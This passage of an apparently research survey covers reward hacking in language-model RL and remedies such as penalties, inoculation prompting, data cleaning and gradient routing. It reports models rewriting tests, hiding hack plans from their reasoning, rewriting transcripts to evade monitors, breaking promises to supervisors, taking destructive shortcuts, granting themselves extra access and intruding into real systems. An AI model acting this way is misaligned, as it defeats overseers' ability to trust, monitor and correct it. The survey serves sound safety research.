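According to the workshop version, the best interventions across both environments matched the performance of models trained without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. The 2026 follow-up shows that this result depended heavily on the monitor's settings. A probe with a standard penalty did not reduce sycophancy. The researchers then lowered the threshold, which raised the detection rate from 18% to 75% and the share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged from 10% to 48%. They also switched to screening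 and replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. Together, these changes reduced sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points despite the many false alarms. A stronger judge with a lower threshold and easier questions reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points without reducing accuracy.

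The same changes were less reliable in a third environment, where the model wrote short biographies. Its reward combined the share of true claims, the quality of the writing and the number of claims, up to a cap of 15. When the researchers doubled the weight of the number of claims, the model filled its answers with invented dates and places. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of supported claims fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The cap did not prevent this because the model could reach it with false claims. An improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points, but an improved probe lowered it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its own data but only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

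### Permitting the hack during training

Inoculation prompting requires no monitor. During training, a system prompt tells the model that hacking is allowed or even wanted, and the developer removes the prompt afterwards. The model should learn to hack when it sees the instruction rather than as a general habit. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example prompt that lists several known hacks. One version tells the model to use them whenever it can because this helps the developers test their environments, and calls hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

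In the 2025 experiments, the researchers used prompts that told the model its only goal was to pass the tests, asked it to look for loopholes, or described the loophole exactly. They also combined the exact description with each of the other two prompts. They expected the models to hack during training, so they judged each prompt by how often the models hacked after it was removed. Some models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost as much as they would have without inoculation. Combining the prompt about passing the tests with the description of the loophole reduced this hacking the most, but it also reduced coding performance the most.

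*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports similarly uneven protection in RL on coding tasks. Models trained with inoculation prompts hacked in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the test's system prompt, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without protection. The lowest average hacking rate had a spread of 17 points.

A user may also be able to bring the behaviour back by typing an instruction similar to the inoculation prompt. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English prompt with a new token that users can't type. They first train the token to stand for the unwanted behaviour, then use it as the inoculation prompt, and delete it before releasing the model. They tested this by fine-tuning three models on fixed examples, not with RL.

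After ordinary fine-tuning on one set of examples, which showed models gaming a performance measure, a Qwen model scored 78 out of 100 for gaming on new requests. Training with the new token lowered this to 15, and training with an English instruction lowered it about as much. When the researchers put the English instruction back in the prompt, 14.7% of the answers that the model trained with it gave to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1.6% for the model trained with the token. The method failed on two other tasks, sycophancy and harassment.

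The same study also tested gradient routing, which sends updates from flagged examples into a separate set of parameters that the developer deletes after training. This lowered the Qwen model's gaming score to 11, but it can also remove useful skills. On a programming task, training with gradient routing broke down and the model's share of correct code fell to 0.1%, compared with 65% for the token method.

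Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training runs, mainly to stop reward hacking from leading to other kinds of bad behaviour. A later section covers those runs.

### Hacks inherited from fine-tuning data

Penalties, screening and inoculation all act during RL. *Countdown-Code* shows that a developer can sometimes prevent hacking earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers. In the paper's task, the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It receives a solution file and a test file, and may edit both. It can cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

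The researchers collected about 16,000 example answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This is a common way to clean training data, but here it also kept hacks, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it could not find a solution. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

Of eight models trained with RL alone, only two learned to hack. After fine-tuning on these few examples, other models still almost never hacked at first, but some learned to within 100 RL steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80% to 90% during training, but Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, never learned to hack.

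A small share of hacks in the fine-tuning examples can be enough for RL to amplify. If a fine-tuned model hacked in 1.2% of its attempts, the same rate as in its examples, about 9% of groups of eight attempts would contain a hack for GRPO to reinforce. The form of the hack also suggests that the model learned it from the examples. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through RL alone, changed the target number.

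### Cleaning the data once or penalising hacks throughout RL

The researchers compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. When they removed every hack from the fine-tuning examples and then ran the same RL, hacking stayed near zero through all five passes over the RL problems. The model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any remedy. This comparison also shows that the hacks in the examples caused the hacking, rather than fine-tuning in general. The Qwen team's experiments in the previous section had left open whether cleaning the imitation data would only delay hacking, but here the effect lasted the whole run.

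The penalty runs started from the contaminated model. A detected hack earned $1 - p$ instead of 1, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and honest performance recovered and kept improving. Even under the largest penalty, a detected hack earned 0.25, more than an honest failure. By the condition above, this penalty works only on problems that the model solves more than 25% of the time. This may explain why penalties succeeded here, where the model learned to solve most problems, and why they may do worse on harder tasks.

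The penalties also reduced hacking on other programming tasks, where the model cheated by writing code that worked only for the tests it could see. Another language model judged which solutions were hacks, and the table gives their share among those that passed the visible tests.

| Test set | Without a penalty | With the largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| LeetCode problems | 0.14 | 0.03 |

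On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the rate had been 0.03 before this training, so the penalty removed most of the increase. These figures are for penalties alone, so they don't show whether cleaning the data would have worked better on other tasks.

Instructions not to touch the tests also stopped the hacking, but they made the model worse at solving problems honestly. A strict version reduced its honest success rate to zero, and a milder one left it at about 40%. Inoculation prompting did better. With a prompt that described the loophole exactly, the model hacked in nearly all attempts during training but almost never after the prompt was removed. However, it solved fewer problems early in training and only partly recovered.

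### What each remedy needs

The remedies differ in what the developer must know and when the work has to happen.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the fine-tuning data | Whether each example is really correct | Once, before RL |
| Penalise hacks | Which rollouts are hacks | On every rollout |
| Screen out hacks | Which rollouts are hacks or close to it | On every rollout |
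| Inoculation prompting | Roughly what the hack looks like | When writing the prompt |
| Reward true correctness | Whether each rollout is really correct | On every rollout |

In *Countdown-Code*, cleaning the data meant checking about 16,000 examples, while the RL run produced more than 100,000 rollouts. A developer could therefore use a slower, more careful check on the examples. The examples must not be able to alter this check, as they could with the original filter.

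Penalties also required little computation in this environment, because every hack changed a file, and a program can detect this by comparing the files before and after, without knowing the correct answer. Most hacks are harder to recognise. For example, a solution that works only for the visible tests leaves the test file unchanged, and the researchers needed a language model to find such cases. The language model's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

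Clean data doesn't stop a model from learning a hack it can discover by itself. Two of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* did so, and Qwen3-4B learned to replace `run_tests()` without any fine-tuning on hacks. The developers of such a model would still need a monitor or a better environment. Both loopholes in this section can be closed simply by keeping the tests where the model's code can't change them. *Countdown-Code* recommends making the test files read-only, in addition to cleaning the data. Penalties, screening and inoculation are more useful for loopholes that the developer can't close or hasn't yet found, but the best results in these experiments came from monitors and prompts that already described the loophole.

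## Penalties that hide a hack instead of removing it

The monitors in the previous section caught fewer hacks as training went on, because the models learned hacks that the monitors missed. A penalty encourages this whenever two ways of hacking earn the same reward and the monitor recognises only one of them. The problem is especially clear when the penalty depends on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Developers value this text because a model that is about to cheat often writes down its plan, but the model can stop mentioning the plan and still carry it out.

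### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

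| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who searched only the reasoning for hacking-related terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features did, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Hacking-related terms fell much more than that, so the model probably also used fewer of them when it did mention a hack.

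In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking in the penalised run. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since a model with an exploitable grader may hack more over time anyway. Google gives the penalised run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

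OpenAI had found the same pattern in 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and it learned to cheat without stating that intention in its reasoning.

### How the advantage favours silence

Suppose eight rollouts for a hard task include three successful hacks and five honest failures. The model mentions the hack in two of the three. A hack earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and the penalty is 1. The table shows the advantages under GRPO.

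| Penalty | Each mentioned hack | Unmentioned hack | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| On hacks that the reasoning mentions | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| On every hack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty on reasoning doubles the silent hack's advantage, because the two mentioned hacks no longer raise the group's average reward. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so an update reinforces or discourages a hack and the sentence that mentions it together. The advantages across the three hacks add up to 2.65 − 2 × 0.38 = +1.89 for hacking and −0.76 for mentioning it, so the update makes hacking more likely and mentions of it less likely. This sum is only a rough guide, because tokens differ in how much they respond to an update.

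The penalty applies only to hacks that the model mentions, so it also weakens as the model stops mentioning them. In Google's run, the share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. With a penalty of 1 and no false alarms, the condition in the previous section implies that hacking would at first have earned more reward on average than honest work only on tasks that the model solved less than 11% of the time. By the end, that threshold would have risen to 36%. A larger penalty would reduce the average reward for hacking, but it would also widen the reward gap between mentioned and unmentioned hacks.

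Developers can still use the reasoning to find hacks if they keep the findings out of the reward, as Reflection did for Beam, but the reasoning may still become harder to read. Koller (2026) proves in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that RL with verifiable rewards places no limit on how far the language of the reasoning can drift from ordinary usage, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. In his experiments, strange language appeared when the model had to learn a kind of reasoning that the base model could not produce. He also proves that any limit on the drift limits the expected reward. Rewarding readable reasoning may therefore reduce performance, though the loss may be small in practice.

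### Similar accidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has exposed its models' reasoning to the training reward at least three times. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticises the company for this in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

| Models | Cause | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Apparently unclear priorities about whether to avoid it | Not given |
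| Opus 4.6 | Technical error | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Another technical error, long unnoticed | About 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes |

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first technical error. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a reasonably reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. One proposal is to read 100 random examples of the exact text that the graders receive. If 8% of all such texts contained reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one in those 100 would be over 99.9%. For the error that affected under 0.01% of samples, the chance would be at most 1%. A second proposal, which would work better for rare errors, is to have a program change only the reasoning in many rollouts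 and check whether the reward changes.

Redwood Research credits Anthropic for disclosing all three incidents itself. A reader's comment under the post quotes a statement that the larger error affected only tasks with graphical interfaces, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. Redwood Research also acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report relied little on the ability to monitor reasoning, so the company had less reason to prioritize the problem.

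It is unclear how much harm the accidents did. One Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doubts that the accidents are the main cause. Anthropic's models sometimes reason in their final output, which graders do see, so ordinary training may already discourage them from writing some thoughts down. The researcher expects such pressure mostly to change what a model writes when it doesn't need written reasoning, and not to make it much better at solving hard problems without visible reasoning. If so, simple hacks would disappear from the visible reasoning before hacks that take many steps to plan. Developers may also use one model's reasoning as training examples for the next, which could then learn to leave out the same things.

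### Sending flagged updates to parameters that are later deleted

Penalising the action instead of the reasoning avoids some of this, but it still favours any hack that the monitor can't recognise. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) proposes leaving the reward unchanged. In its method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT), the monitor is used only to select which parameters a rollout can change.

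They freeze the original model and add two equally large sets of neurons, called adapters, to each of its layers. The "retain" adapter should learn the task, and the "forget" adapter should learn the hacks. Each training step then works as follows:

1. With both adapters switched on, the policy writes rollouts in the target environment, where it can hack.
2. With only the retain adapter on, it writes rollouts in an "anchor" environment, which has a similar structure but no loophole.
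3. The monitor flags rollouts from the target environment that it recognises as hacks. They keep their full reward.
4. The program calculates the advantages. For each group in the target environment, it subtracts the average reward of the unflagged rollouts and divides by the standard deviation of the whole group. If the monitor flagged every rollout, it subtracts the average of the whole group instead.
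5. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, with double weight. Unflagged rollouts from the target environment update both adapters, and anchor rollouts update only the retain adapter.

At the end of training, the developer deletes the forget adapter, which changes the model. Without the anchor rollouts, training would never directly improve the version that the developer will release.

GRAFT also makes a small change to AdamW, a standard algorithm for updating a model's parameters. AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which would cancel the effect of the double weight and the missing rollouts on the update's overall size. GRAFT therefore calculates that estimate as if every rollout counted once for each adapter that was switched on when the policy wrote it.

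### What GRAFT removed

The main RL test used Qwen3-8B in the *Countdown-Code* environment, where a model can edit both its solution and the test that checks it. Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the contaminated examples from that study, after which it hacked in 4.7% of its attempts. They then trained it with RL using a monitor that caught every hack of one kind and no others.

With a penalty, the model stopped using the kind of hack the monitor recognised but hacked in another way in about 26% of its rollouts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen a hacking rate of zero. Penalties of other sizes gave similar results.

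| Training method | Hacking after training | Success in a version without loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Most rollouts | Far below the starting model, with two of three runs collapsing |
| Anchor environment only | Not learned | Slightly above the starting model |
| Inoculation prompting | Reduced but not eliminated | Below GRAFT |
| Two adapters, no routing | About 22% | Equal to GRAFT |
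| GRAFT | Almost none | About 16 percentage points above the starting model |

Before the deletion, the model trained with GRAFT hacked in up to 38% of its rollouts. Afterwards, the rate was close to zero for every kind of hack, including those the monitor could never flag. The model trained without routing kept hacking, so deleting half of the new parameters isn't enough by itself. The improvement also didn't come only from the anchor environment, a set of LeetCode problems. The GRAFT results are averages over eight runs, and the others are averages over three. In a variant where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

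Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six simple environments with monitors that caught only some forms of hack. They compared GRAFT with penalties and with screening, both of which left few hacks that the monitors could recognise but many that they couldn't. GRAFT left the least hacking overall and improved task performance, though task performance was often better with a penalty.

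These small environments had no suitable loophole-free counterpart, so the researchers used the target environment as the anchor, with only the retain adapter switched on and a penalty for flagged hacks. The released version therefore had some training against the monitor, though much less than in the penalty runs. Without the anchor rollouts, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third. On Qwen3-8B, leaving out the anchor rollouts made no significant difference.

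In a third experiment, Ward and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks. They labelled only a fifth of the hacks and sent those to the forget adapter, so about 44% of the remaining examples were hacks. The rates below are from 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told the model to subvert the task.

| Model | Tasks hacked when told to hack |
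|---|---|
| Before training | About 30% |
| Trained after removing every hack from the data | About 30% |
| Two adapters, no routing | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained on clean data. It hacked on none of 99 tasks, but its true hack rate could still be as high as 3%. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the two adapters without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run. Refusing to hack on request can also be a fault, since some users have legitimate reasons to ask for a hack. Ward and colleagues treat the result only as evidence that GRAFT weakens the tendency to hack.

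### Why it could remove hacks that the monitor missed

An unflagged hack updates both adapters, so the retain adapter could learn it. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it may learn little.

A model that already uses a known hack may have little to gain from a new one. The table shows the advantage of a single undetected hack in two groups of eight, assuming that a hack earns 1, an honest failure earns 0 and a penalty cancels the whole reward.

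| Other rollouts in the group | With a penalty | With GRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 caught hacks, 5 honest failures | +2.65 | +1.72 |
| 7 caught hacks | +2.65 | 0 |

With GRAFT, caught hacks keep their reward and become common, so the model gradually moves from the first group towards the second. A missed hack then earns no more than its competitors and isn't reinforced. A penalty makes caught hacks less likely, so the second group doesn't become common, and missed hacks still compete with honest failures, which they can easily beat. In the Qwen3-8B runs, the unflagged kinds of hack never became common during training.

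This can't explain the results of the fine-tuning experiment, where the examples were fixed. It also can't explain the results in some of the small RL environments, where the model kept producing hacks that the monitor couldn't recognise.

The second possibility resembles inoculation prompting. The program calculates each update with both adapters on. If the forget adapter has learned from the caught hacks to make all hacks likely, the model has little left to learn from a missed hack. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the forget adapter raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and the retain adapter changes less. In fine-tuning, this reduction applies to every example of a missed hack. In RL, the model would also write the hack more often as $p$ rose, which could offset the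 smaller change from each rollout.

Finally, the forget adapter may absorb the update from a missed hack. Once it contains features related to hacking, the update may strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. The evidence for this is weak. Earlier research found that the gradients for unwanted examples were concentrated in the parameters meant for them, but Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation in their exploratory runs. In the fine-tuning experiment, GRAFT worked better than a method that trained the forget adapter on labelled hacks first and then froze it, so acting as a ready-made inoculation does not fully explain the forget adapter's effect.

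### Costs and limits of GRAFT

All three explanations require the caught hacks to have something in common with the missed ones, or to replace them during training. If neither is true, the retain adapter can learn the missed hacks and GRAFT fails. Honest solutions also update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter may remove some of what the model learned about the task. Africa and Holmes saw a severe loss of this kind when they tried another form of gradient routing on a programming task.

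The model may also stop solving problems honestly during training. In a group with seven caught hacks and one honest solution, the honest solution gets an advantage of zero, just as a missed hack would. In some settings, the policy eventually produced only hacks, leaving no honest solutions to reinforce. GRAFT also needs extra rollouts for the anchor environment, which may be hard to build because it must be free of loopholes and close enough to the target task. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that people can check.

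The researchers chose RL environments where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. The monitors in the RL experiments were simple rules, so the experiments also don't show how well GRAFT works with a language model as judge. Each task required only one response, and the largest model in the RL experiments had eight billion parameters. In the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers chose the labelled hacks at random, whereas a real monitor would tend to miss the same kinds of hack repeatedly.

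Developers can combine penalties with routing. With several monitors, they could use the most reliable ones for penalties and the rest for routing. With a single monitor, they could penalize only the anchor rollouts, as Ward and colleagues did in the small environments.

### Do fewer hacks mean a different motive?

Hacking can drop because the model has become less inclined to pursue reward for its own sake, or only because it expects the grader to punish hacks. The model writes honest code in both cases, so the reward doesn't show which one happened.

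Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to measure the difference by changing what a model believes about its grader. Researchers from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI behaviour, and OpenAI wrote synthetic documents that resembled news articles and academic papers. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents where the grader rewards a feature $f$ and some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward seeking is

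$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is the grader's preference, $D$ is the other authority's preference and $\neg f$ is the opposite of $f$. Suppose $f$ is a compact way of building lists in Python. If the first copy uses it in 80% of cases and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The comparison needs both copies because a model that has read that graders like compact lists might use them more only because it assumes users like them too, or because the documents drew attention to them. Stating the preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each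 model showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please.

They then applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from an RL run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training continued. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, so RL had made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authorities in general.

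An honesty test showed a larger change. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of the RL run | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

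Each rate comes from about 300 samples, so sampling error can't explain the late gap. Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise about 87% of the time. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty made it behave well, but a developer who saw only the good behaviour would have had no reason to suspect that it could change so easily.

Written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal this motive. In separate tests, two versions from the same family reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at graders in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to satisfy a grader without writing about one. Penalizing mentions of graders would probably increase that share.

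Hacking and reward seeking also seem to be related. Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Another model trained to hack, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned hacking less deeply. Neither result shows that stopping the hacks would reverse the change. Højmark and colleagues argue that penalties might only update a model's beliefs about what graders reward in particular situations. They haven't tested this with penalties, screening or GRAFT.

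The increase during RL may not occur in every model. The blogger vigji tried to replicate it by comparing published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and found no comparable effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 4 December 2026). Olmo and o3 differ in their training tasks, the amount of RL and probably their ability to reason about graders, so this result doesn't contradict the o3 measurements. But it suggests that RL with verifiable rewards isn't enough by itself to produce reward seeking.

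Methods that aim to change a model's motives are also hard to evaluate because a motive could survive even when tests outside the training environments look good. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, points out that inoculation prompting is supposed to link hacking to following instructions rather than seeking reward, but might instead reinforce reward seeking and tie it to features of the training environments. Removing a model's knowledge about graders could also backfire. A model that follows instructions too literally only when a program grades it might do the same when working with people if it could no longer tell the two situations apart.

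### Why varied training might favour reward seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative theory of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

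Suppose a model goes through 1,000 updates, and each update that reinforces a strategy multiplies that strategy's odds by 1.01. A narrow trick works in only one environment, while reasoning about the grader works in all of them but starts out 1,000 times less likely than the trick.

| Environments | Growth of each narrow trick | Growth of the general strategy | Relative gain of the general strategy |
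|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 times | 20,959 times | 145 times |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 20,959 times | 7,749 times |

The general strategy doesn't make up its initial disadvantage with two environments, but it overtakes the narrow tricks with ten, because each trick then gets only 100 updates. The example assumes that both strategies earn the same reward and that what the model learns in one environment transfers fully to the others. If it transfers poorly, the general strategy's advantage shrinks.

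*Physics of RL*, an earlier paper, describes a similar trade-off in a mathematical toy model. The less likely reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate. The boundary at which it starts to dominate is almost a straight line on a log-log plot. Van der Weij and colleagues, by contrast, also tested their framework on real RL pipelines.

The prediction is a problem for developers because varied training is also a standard way to teach general skills and prevent narrow tricks. However, trying to do what the user wants is a general strategy too, and it can get as much reward as reward seeking when the grader rewards only real solutions. Reward seeking has a clear advantage when the grader also rewards other things, so the effect of adding environments should depend partly on how many of them contain loopholes.

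## Anthropic's 2026 production runs: rollback, freeze and repair of tasks

The experiments in the last two sections used a few known loopholes, and the researchers could repeat short runs with different seeds. A production run mixes many environments, nobody knows all their loopholes, and repeating the run would cost too much. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company dealt with hacking under these conditions. Anthropic mainly repaired the tasks, but it also discarded three days of training, stopped changing its environments for a month and later paused part of its RL.

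### Three days of discarded training

In February 2026 Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of customers in April. The model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes when the prompt didn't. It also kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats.

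Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments to prevent it from learning them again, and resumed training.

Repairing the environments without the rollback might have left the habits in place. If a test suite grades a coding task, a note to an imaginary reviewer doesn't change the score, so on average training doesn't discourage such notes. Penalizing them could have taught the model to stop writing them while still trying to please a reviewer. Restoring the old weights avoids both problems.

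A rollback loses little work only if someone notices the problem early. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, tended to hack, but Anthropic didn't detect this until late in training, when a rollback would have discarded far more work. The company has been building tools to monitor RL since then.

### What the training monitors caught

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) describes the checks on Mythos Preview's training. Before the run, Anthropic reviewed environments to find any that a model could hack or whose reward didn't match the prompt. During the run, monitors examined rollouts. Anthropic also used inoculation prompting, which permits a hack during training, as a backup in case some hacking got through.

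The review found many problems, including possible hacks, and Anthropic fixed them. It missed others, so the model trained on some faulty environments. Anthropic hasn't measured what share of the problems the review finds.

It did test a key component of the monitoring on a set of realistic hacks. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough for Anthropic to rate them as severe problems if they appeared in training. It didn't reliably catch the following:

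- doing only the part of a task that the grader would check, or seeking out tasks that offered "free points"
- stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it
- trying to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor took for inefficiency
- a hack that the inoculation prompt had described as permissible

In the last case, the instruction meant to keep the hack from affecting the model's wider behaviour also led the monitor to accept the hack.

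The 90% refers to kinds of hack, not individual rollouts, so it is hard to compare with the detection rates in the earlier experiments. Finding a faulty environment is also easier than finding every hack in it. Suppose a monitor flags only 5% of the rollouts that use a certain hack. If 100 rollouts use it, the chance of at least one flag is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or over 99%. Someone can then inspect the environment and close the loophole. If the same monitor were used for screening or a penalty, about 95 of the 100 hacks would still earn their full reward. A developer who repairs environments can therefore use a much weaker monitor, as long as people investigate its flags and there aren't too many false alarms.

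Anthropic also tested whether a model could disguise its hacks. Researchers took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When the researchers allowed up to ten rounds of five versions each and let the model read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold.

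Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models directly against these monitors. If it did, a long RL run would give the model far more than 50 attempts to evade them, although the model would learn only from the reward and wouldn't see the monitor's reasoning. The test's result supports keeping the monitors out of the reward.

The findings still influence training indirectly. When the monitors detect a hack, Anthropic looks for the cause and repairs the reward or the environment. For other misbehaviour, it keeps three sets of data separate. Monitors and audits identify the problem, researchers test remedies on a small fixed evaluation that recreates it, and the new training data come from a third source. This separation makes a remedy less likely to improve only the test results.

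During early use inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive shortcuts or gave itself more access than its task required. Anthropic then added training environments that provoke and penalise this behaviour. They reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the task, so the model gains nothing by hiding the same shortcut better. In some environments, the misbehaviour has already happened when the episode begins, and the model learns to admit it and avoid making things worse.

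Anthropic concluded that it had reduced the direct effects of reward hacking on Mythos Preview but not eliminated them.

### A month without changes

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Its monitoring had grown from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training, but a person still had to decide each flagged case. When engineers traced how graders had accidentally been given the model's reasoning, they found several misconfigurations and other problems that had built up in the code.

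In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software, and every reward and environment now has to follow an agreed specification. Meanwhile, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, which each repaired environment had to pass before returning to a training run.

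During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The reasons included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the share with a known hack was presumably smaller.

Removing broken tasks also helps prevent hacking. If the grader accepts no honest solution to a task, only cheating can earn the reward, and every update that contains a successful cheat reinforces it. A penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer would then remove the incentive to cheat only if the monitor caught every cheat, by the penalty condition from the section on overwritable tests.

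Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and the monitors flag 90 of those along with 90 sound ones. Half of all flags are then false alarms, so reviewers get used to dismissing flags. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct ones, they leave 18 faulty environments in training, more than the 10 that the monitors missed. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working to make the monitors more precise.

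### The August pauses

In July and August 2026, several models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported three incidents in an outside company's test environment, which had internet access by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute reported another involving Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. During an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

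Both developers then paused some of their RL. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause for its latest models intended for release.

| Measure | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rollback, February | Nothing, but one run lost its recent progress | 3 days of training |
| Anthropic's freeze, April | Changes to production environments | About a month |
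| Anthropic's pause, August | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI's pause, summer | RL on the latest models intended for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | The whole run | Still on hold on 18 August |

These periods don't convert directly into lost computation, because the freeze stopped developers from changing tasks but not necessarily from training on existing ones, and paused GPUs can do other work. Neither company gives a figure in GPU-hours, although OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements.

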